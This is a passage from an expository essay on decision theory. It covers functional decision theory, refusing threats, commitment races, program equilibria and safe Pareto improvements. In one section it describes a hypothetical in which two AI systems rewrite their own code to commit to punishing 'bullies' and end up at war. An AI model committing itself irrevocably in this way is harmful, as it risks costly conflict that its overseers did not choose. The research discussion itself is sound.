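The paradox comes from judging whether the twins are the same by their two choices. A defender of FDT can say that the twins run the same function if they would respond in the same way to each possible input, and that this is true or false before either of them chooses. The agent then supposes that the function returns "cooperate", and so that both twins cooperate, instead of holding her twin's actual defection fixed. She should therefore cooperate. If her twin has defected anyway, either something interfered with one of them or they weren't running the same function. This removes the circularity, but an agent who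 cooperates when her twin has defected gets nothing when she could have had $1,000. People who think she should respond to all the facts will object to that, as they do to FDT's advice in Bomb.

### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026 Armstrong proposed a version of FDT he calls pragmatic FDT. He concedes that FDT as its authors state it relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined notion of sameness, but he regards these as faults in its formulation. Under his proposal, an agent should count two processes as equivalent when she can construct a correspondence between them and check that it holds. He doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same.

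Let f be the rule that takes the agent's inputs to her choices, and g the rule that another process follows. An isomorphism φ pairs the inputs of f with the inputs of g, and the outputs of f with the outputs of g, so that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that it covers. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes the minus sign on each output. It can also group inputs together, so that every way of typing 2 + 2 counts as one input. It doesn't have to cover everything the two processes do. For twins in a prisoner's dilemma it may be enough to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

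The agent then decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she expects from it. This is her default.
2. She looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the rule f that would be best if choosing it also set the other process to match. She allows for the possibility that the isomorphism is false.
4. If the best of these rules beats the default, she adopts it. Otherwise she follows CDT.

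If q is the probability that the isomorphism is true, the value of a rule f in the third step is

q · E(V | do(f), do(φ∘f∘φ⁻¹)) + (1 − q) · E(V | do(f))

Here φ∘f∘φ⁻¹ is the agent's rule translated into the other process's inputs and outputs.

As worded, the comparison with the default gives unstable advice. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation, and the agent is sure that she will one-box and therefore that box B is full. CDT then values taking both boxes at $1,001,000. The best she can do with the isomorphism is $1,000,000, so she follows the default and takes both. But if she expects to do that, she thinks box B is empty and the default is worth only $1,000, so one-boxing looks better again. A CDT agent deciding where to meet Death keeps changing her mind in the same way.

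To fix this, she should evaluate taking both boxes under the same assumption about the simulation. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more, so she one-boxes if q is above 0.1%.

Armstrong thinks people already know how to look for isomorphisms. They are easiest to find between exact copies or in faithful simulations, and next easiest between instances of the same code on different machines or different programs that do the same task. Two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a very low offer. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one that makes it behave differently from her. If a predictor claims a good record, she can use randomised trials to check whether the predictor is following her decisions or a superficial correlate such as a gene.

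This deals with the calculator example and makes the economy example much less troubling. An agent has to consider only isomorphisms that she can find, has reason to believe in and can gain from, and Armstrong says nobody has proposed a plausible one between his brain and the US economy. He accepts MacAskill's point about sharp changes and says there are even more of them than MacAskill thought. They occur where a usable isomorphism appears or changes. An agent two-boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually if the predictor is a shrewd person with good instincts. She one-boxes against a predictor who simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, her best rule is to one-box inside it and two-box outside.

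Pragmatic FDT also suggests an answer to Bentham's Bulldog, who demands a kind of similarity that isn't mere correlation. A simulation responds to inputs as the agent would, even when somebody chose those inputs to make the two differ. A gene stays the same whatever problem the agent faces, so it doesn't match her decision process. The algorithm that reads the lesion doesn't match it either, because it responds to the lesion and not to her inputs, so she can smoke.

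But this answer becomes weaker as the isomorphism covers fewer inputs. Armstrong allows an isomorphism that covers only what matters for the decision. In Newcomb's problem that could be a single input with two possible outputs, and we can pair "two boxes" with having the gene and "one box" with not having it. If the gene predicts people's choices perfectly, this pairing always holds. Armstrong excludes it by saying we would need to see the gene change depending on the agent's decision. But we never see a finished simulation change either, so he has to rely on how the simulation responds to other inputs. He doesn't say how many other inputs an isomorphism has to cover. If it has to cover nearly all of them, only near-copies of the agent count, but if one is enough, the theory is close to EDT.

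Pragmatic FDT doesn't explain why an isomorphism should guide choice. The agent acts as though she determines the other process's output along with her own, even if that process finished running years ago, and a causal theorist will ask why she should. Armstrong avoids a general theory of impossible suppositions by using a fixed procedure that stops before it reaches a contradiction. He admits that this procedure has failures of its own, for instance against a predictor who rewarded agents for choosing their second-best option. Under pragmatic FDT, the right choice also depends on how good the agent is at finding isomorphisms, so two people in the same situation may rightly choose differently.

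### Predictors as players

Armstrong also made the comparison between predictors and players in a game that came up in the discussion of Bomb*. His "straight predictor" forecasts what will actually happen and doesn't visibly change the agent's situation in response, as in the original Newcomb problem. A "counterfactual predictor" forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as in Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker. The proposer in the ultimatum game does this too. She proposes how to split some money with another player, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. She makes a fair offer because she expects a greedy one to be rejected.

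Armstrong claims that one can always rewrite a counterfactual predictor as a player who maximises utility. He turns Bomb into a ransomware case. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to putting the bomb in Left. The company can pay $100, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and lose its data. He adds only that the extortionist loses something if the company refuses, so the extortionist has a reason not to attack companies that would refuse. The agent who burns in Bomb then corresponds to the rare company that gets attacked despite its policy of refusing.

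Nicolas Macé describes a perfect predictor as a player who sees what the agent does and makes the best response to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower reacts. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who suggests that people's only mistake is failing to formalise problems with very good predictors, not using the wrong decision theory. If so, FDT would be a way to turn an ambiguous problem into one that standard methods can solve.

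As with Demski's game trees, a causal theorist can agree about the games but deny that they are the original problems. CDT would also recommend taking only box B if the predictor filled it after watching the agent choose, but in Newcomb's problem she has filled it or left it empty before the agent chooses.

The nationality predictor shows that the translation into a game also depends on the question it was meant to avoid. Before we can decide which game to write down, we have to know whether the forecast responds to the agent's choice or only to something that correlates with it. The nationality predictor sees the agent's passport and not her move, so it isn't a follower that responds to what she does, and she should take both boxes.

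## Does refusing threats work when the other side can also commit?

Refusing a threat, like taking one box, only helps if somebody else's behaviour depends on it. Most of the blackmailers considered so far threaten a victim only if they expect her to pay. But a blackmailer could decide to threaten everybody, whether or not they would pay, and a policy of refusing wouldn't stop him.

Take a game with these payoffs, listing the target's first:

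- If there is no threat, they get (0, 0).
- If there is a threat and she pays, they get (−1, +1).
- If there is a threat and she refuses, they get (−10, −5).

Suppose a share u of blackmailers threaten everybody, while the rest predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay. Paying costs the target 1, and a carried-out threat costs her 10. If she can't tell which kind of blackmailer she has met, a policy of refusing costs her 10u on average, because only those who threaten everybody will threaten her. An FDT agent therefore refuses if u is below 10%. If she can tell, she pays those who threaten everybody and refuses the rest.

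But a blackmailer who knew this about her would do better to stop predicting and become someone who threatens everybody, because he would then get 1 from her instead of nothing. She can remove this incentive by paying only those who would have threatened her anyway and refusing those who became indiscriminate to get paid. To do that, she has to know how a blackmailer came to threaten everybody, and he has good reason to hide it.

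### Two stable outcomes

The same game looks like this when each side chooses a policy:

| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens | −1, +1 | −10, −5 |
| Blackmailer doesn't threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

"Never threaten, always refuse" is stable, because neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. If the blackmailer started threatening, he would go from 0 to −5, and the target would gain nothing by switching to a policy of paying. But "always threaten, always pay" is stable too. If the target started refusing, she would go from −1 to −10, and if the blackmailer stopped threatening, he would go from 1 to 0.

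The case for refusing assumes that the blackmailer predicts the target. Suppose instead that the target predicts the blackmailer, and that he follows FDT. If his decision function returns "threaten regardless", she foresees this and pays, so he gets 1. If it returns "threaten only people who would pay", she commits to refusing, and he gets 0. He should therefore threaten regardless. FDT thus recommends holding firm to either side when the other side is adapting to it. If both predict perfectly, all their predictions would be correct in either stable outcome, so mutual prediction doesn't determine which one occurs.

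Subgame optimality, the standard that Demski contrasted with FDT's in discussing Bomb, selects the outcome that favours the blackmailer. Once he has made the threat, the target does better to pay, so only "always threaten, always pay" meets the standard. Rejecting subgame optimality, as defenders of FDT do, allows the other outcome but doesn't show that it will occur.

### Commitment races

If the side that adapts does worse, each side has a reason to fix its policy before thinking about the other's. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how this can go wrong for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the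 game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

The threat game becomes a game of Chicken once both sides can commit. Suppose each side can either commit immediately, without knowing what the other has done, or wait and respond. If only one commits, the other gives way. If both wait, assume each has an even chance of getting its preferred outcome.

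| | Blackmailer commits to threaten | Blackmailer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Target commits to refuse | −10, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Target waits | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 |

The target does better to commit if she thinks there is less than a 1 in 19 chance that the blackmailer has committed, and he does better to commit if he thinks there is less than a 1 in 11 chance that she has. If both think so, both commit and get the worst result in the table for each of them, even though neither has miscalculated. Being able to commit therefore leaves them with the same problem in a new game, where each chooses whether to commit.

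Kokotajlo's example involves two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain, but they can give different answers. Suppose A and B are dividing 12 units of a good, A can use at most 6, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could get, which is 6 for A and 12 for B, so A gets 4 and B gets 8. If A insists on 6 and B insists on 8, they demand 14 units in total, but only 12 are available.

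One could object that agents this clever would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that they have an incentive to commit early, before they have had time to think it through. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves as thoroughly as a program that rewrites its own code. He isn't certain, though, that commitment races are a big problem.

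Kokotajlo adds that going updateless is like making many commitments at once. If an FDT agent decides to refuse every threat when her prior reflects almost no thought about whom she might meet, she is like a driver who throws out her steering wheel without checking whether the other driver has done the same. She could adopt a policy of learning about her opponents first, but that policy can affect what she learns, because an opponent who foresees it has a reason to commit.

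### Who goes first?

Kokotajlo counts a commitment as "first" if the other agent learns of it before making its own, even if it comes later in time. Each agent learns about the others while making its own choices, and gives way to the commitments it has learned about by then. A blackmailer who won't be born for another century could therefore go first, if his target works out what he will do before she settles her own policy. Her foresight would hurt her, as it hurts the UDT agent who foresees that a human will write 9 and so writes 1.

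When two agents reason about each other without communicating, there may be no fact about who goes first. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes a decision theory called SADT, whose followers test a policy by assuming that the other player will see it and respond. An SADT agent playing Chicken against its own copy expects that if it always goes straight, the copy will learn to swerve. The copy expects the same, so both go straight and crash because each assumes that it moves first.

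An FDT agent avoids this crash because she supposes that her copy does whatever she does, and it is better for both to swerve than for both to go straight. But a blackmailer and his target have different goals and information, so they don't usually compute the same function on the same input. If the target uses FDT and supposes that her function returns "refuse", she learns nothing about what the blackmailer has committed to, unless he is predicting her.

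An obvious defence is to settle one's own policy before thinking about the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist an opponent's influence by not simulating him until she has committed. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now says only that the proposed solution might still keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. In any case, if both sides commit before considering each other, both may commit irrevocably to not backing down.

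### Whom does the agent expect to meet?

An FDT agent cooperates with her twin because she gets more that way, and she would defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it. Two FDT agents with different goals therefore have no general reason to spare each other, and FDT's defenders don't claim that its followers are friendly.

Defenders of functional decision theory argue that a blackmailer's target should refuse him if he makes the threat hoping it will work, because his behaviour then already depends on hers. He could change her behaviour only if he were someone who carries out threats even when he knows for certain that they achieve nothing. Even then, she may do better to refuse if paying him would lead others to commit themselves to carrying out threats in the same way.

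Whether an FDT agent refuses threats depends on which other agents she is likely to meet. Suppose that 10% of her opponents are rocks marked "cooperate", and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with both them and the rocks. She then cooperates with the rocks too, so that the 90% will cooperate with her. Similarly, if most of the agents she might meet made threats by nature and couldn't do otherwise, she would give in. The claim that FDT agents don't give in to threats therefore rests partly on a prediction about other agents.

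The forecast is reasonable if blackmailers notice what works, because any group that rewarded indiscriminate threats would attract more of them. But it doesn't help a target whose blackmailer committed himself before learning anything about people like her.

### Threats and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats also requires a way to tell a threat from an offer. Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game offers the responder $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she is $2 better off than if she had never met him, but $3 worse off than with an even split.

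By one common definition, a threat is a commitment to harm somebody in order to change what they do, even though it also harms oneself. The responder therefore makes a threat if she announces that she will turn down anything below $5. Turning down $2 would cost her $2 and the proposer $8, and she makes the announcement to get a better offer. A proposer who never gives in to threats will still offer her $2, and she will still reject it if she never gives in to greedy proposers. They both get nothing because each thinks the other is a bully and refuses to back down.

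Whether an agent should refuse depends on the baseline we compare outcomes with. If the baseline is what would have happened had the two never met, the blackmailer is making a threat, but the responder should accept $2, or even one cent. If it is a fair division, she has reason to reject the $2, but both sides then have to agree on what is fair, and Kokotajlo's two AI systems did not.

She can reduce the damage by refusing only some of the time. If she thinks $5 each is fair, she can accept the $2 offer with 60% probability. The proposer then makes $4.80 on average from offering $2, less than the $5 he would get by offering an even split. If he sincerely believes he deserves $6 and offers her $4, she can accept with a probability of just under 5/6. They then lose the money about one time in six, instead of every time.

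The same method works in the threat game, where the target needs to refuse only slightly more than one threat in six to make threats unprofitable. If she refuses one in five, the blackmailer loses 0.2 on average per threat. If he has committed to threaten her anyway, she loses 2.8 on average, instead of the 10 she would lose by always refusing. Refusing one in five deters a blackmailer who learns of her policy before he commits, but not one who has already committed because he expected her to pay every time.

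### A guard and an inmate

FDT's printed formula has trouble even with exact copies if they play different roles. Suppose somebody clones an agent and makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each knows her own role, and they play the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, except that the guard gets an extra $100 whatever happens.

The guard considers different outputs of FDT(P, G, guard). Her twin's choice is the output of FDT(P, G, inmate), the same function with a different input. A function can return "defect" for one input and "cooperate" for another, so the guard's graph has no arrow from her output to her twin's. She therefore holds her twin's choice fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so they get $1,100 and $1,000 instead of about a million dollars each. If they had known about the game beforehand, they would have wanted to bind themselves to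 cooperate, so the printed formula doesn't recommend its own use in this game.

Even if we add a computation to the graph that influences both outputs, the guard's choice still doesn't affect her twin's. Pearl's operator cuts the arrows leading into whatever variable the agent sets, so the guard learns nothing about the shared computation when she sets her own output.

The problem disappears if the agent chooses a policy, as in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer. The graph then has a variable for the whole policy, with arrows to both twins' choices. If a fair coin decides who is the guard, the average payoffs per twin are:

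- $1,000,050 if they cooperate in both roles
- $1,050 if they defect in both roles
- $500,550 if they cooperate in only one role

She therefore cooperates in both roles. This reply shows that the objection applies to the printed formula, not to FDT in general.

Choosing policies helps less with threats. Suppose the blackmailer and his target are copies, and a coin decides which is which. If a threat is refused, each loses 7.5 on average, so they avoid that outcome. But "never threaten, always refuse" and "always threaten, always pay" are both worth 0 on average, because a payment only moves 1 from one copy to the other. If the blackmailer and his target aren't copies, they have no shared policy to choose.

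### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that inspecting each other's code allows players to make credible commitments that are impossible in an ordinary game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would do better by submitting a different one.

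Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it searches for. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that two DupocBots cooperate, as two FairBots do, if the limit is high enough. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector as long as its proof system proves only truths.

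A causal theorist can accept all this, because submitting a program has ordinary effects on what the other program does, and the players don't have to think of their choices as outputs of a shared function. But for the same reason, the result doesn't support FDT in cases where neither side reads the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the programs learn nothing about each other, the players are in effect choosing acts in the original game.

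Letting the players read each other's code doesn't determine who gives way to a threat either. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium. They assume that there are two players with the same possible acts, that every program halts, and that players may submit programs that ignore their opponent. Suppose each player submits a program that always performs her equilibrium act. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because that would change only her own act, and no other act would be better for her. The same reasoning applies to the threat game, although its players have different acts, so "never threaten" with "always refuse" and "always threaten" with "always pay" are both program equilibria.

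Programs with conditions only add to the possible outcomes. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) reviews folk theorems, which show that, for various ways of making commitments, any achievable combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what she could guarantee for herself. In the threat game, the target can guarantee −1 by being willing to pay, and the blackmailer can guarantee 0 by making no threats. No threat, full payment and everything in between can therefore all be equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that to agree on one of these outcomes, the players may first have to agree on what would have happened without a deal.

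### Making conflict cheaper

Two sides that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree to make a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or keep its army for defence and let the other country have it.

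| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also have no armies and send only their leaders to make demands, and then no war would follow. Normally neither would go without an army, because a country does better with one whatever the other does.

Each country has appointed a representative to make the decision. The countries can agree to tell both representatives to do without armies, but to treat a clash between the leaders as being as bad as war. The representatives then face the same game as before. If they would have gone to war, the two unarmed leaders now clash instead, and each country's actual payoff is 1. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise it could gain by secretly raising an army.

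A safe Pareto improvement is a change like this one, which is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. They also assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the countries can know that the agreement won't leave either of them worse off without estimating how likely war was. For example, if each representative would have made a demand a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in sixteen, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

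Oesterheld had worked on a similar idea for threats at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, he proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. With a surrogate goal, the target comes to dislike some harmless thing, such as a platinum sphere of a particular size, as much as she dislikes exposure. Blackmailers can then threaten to make the sphere. She still loses 1 if she pays, but if she refuses and the blackmailer makes the sphere, she loses nothing by her original values.

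This works only if she gives in to threats about the sphere as often as she would have given in to real ones. If she refused more often because the sphere is harmless, the blackmailer would go back to threatening exposure. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't settle whether she should refuse, but it makes refusing less harmful to her if the blackmailer has already committed himself.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements that don't require anyone to change what they or their representatives want. The players bind themselves to act in the real game according to which meaningless tokens they choose, and then choose the tokens. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of -9. Under the agreement, the tokens for a crash lead to a real crash only five times in twelve, and each driver's average payoff from them is -2. The agreement also improves the other results enough to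 preserve the game's structure.

They prove when such an agreement is possible for two players who can also deliberately destroy some of their own payoff. The theorem rules it out for the threat game. Both (0, 0) and (−1, +1) are already Pareto optimal, meaning neither side can gain unless the other loses, so a safe improvement has to leave both results unchanged. To keep the game's structure the same, it can only multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. If this leaves two different payoffs unchanged for a player, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, including the −10 and the −5. The theorem doesn't cover surrogate goals because they change what the decision-maker wants.

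The players can also bring in an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe improvement then exists under very mild assumptions, essentially whenever the players' payoffs don't add up to the same total in every outcome. In the threat game the totals are 0, 0 and −15. The players could agree that if the target refuses a threat, the blackmailer won't carry it out, but the target will pay the outsider 10 and the blackmailer will pay 5. Both would have the same reasons as before to threaten, pay or refuse. They can sell this contract to the outsider in advance and share the price, provided that the outsider thinks a refused threat is possible.

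Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) find efficient methods for some kinds of commitment and prove that the problem is computationally hard for others. A game may also have several safe improvements that favour different players, so the players have to bargain over which to use.

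DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. If both players submit such programs and their original demands clash, the programs replace the result with one that is better for both. In Kokotajlo's case, where A demands 6 out of 12 and B demands 8, the programs could first give each side what it would have had by conceding, 4 for A and 6 for B, and then split the remaining 2. Each side must still make the demand it would have made without the program. If A raised its demand because a clash had become less harmful, B would have less reason to take part.

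Both sides also have to set up such programs before their commitments take effect. Schwarz's victim already faces the threat and has no agreement with the blackmailer, so she still has to choose between paying $1 and ruin.
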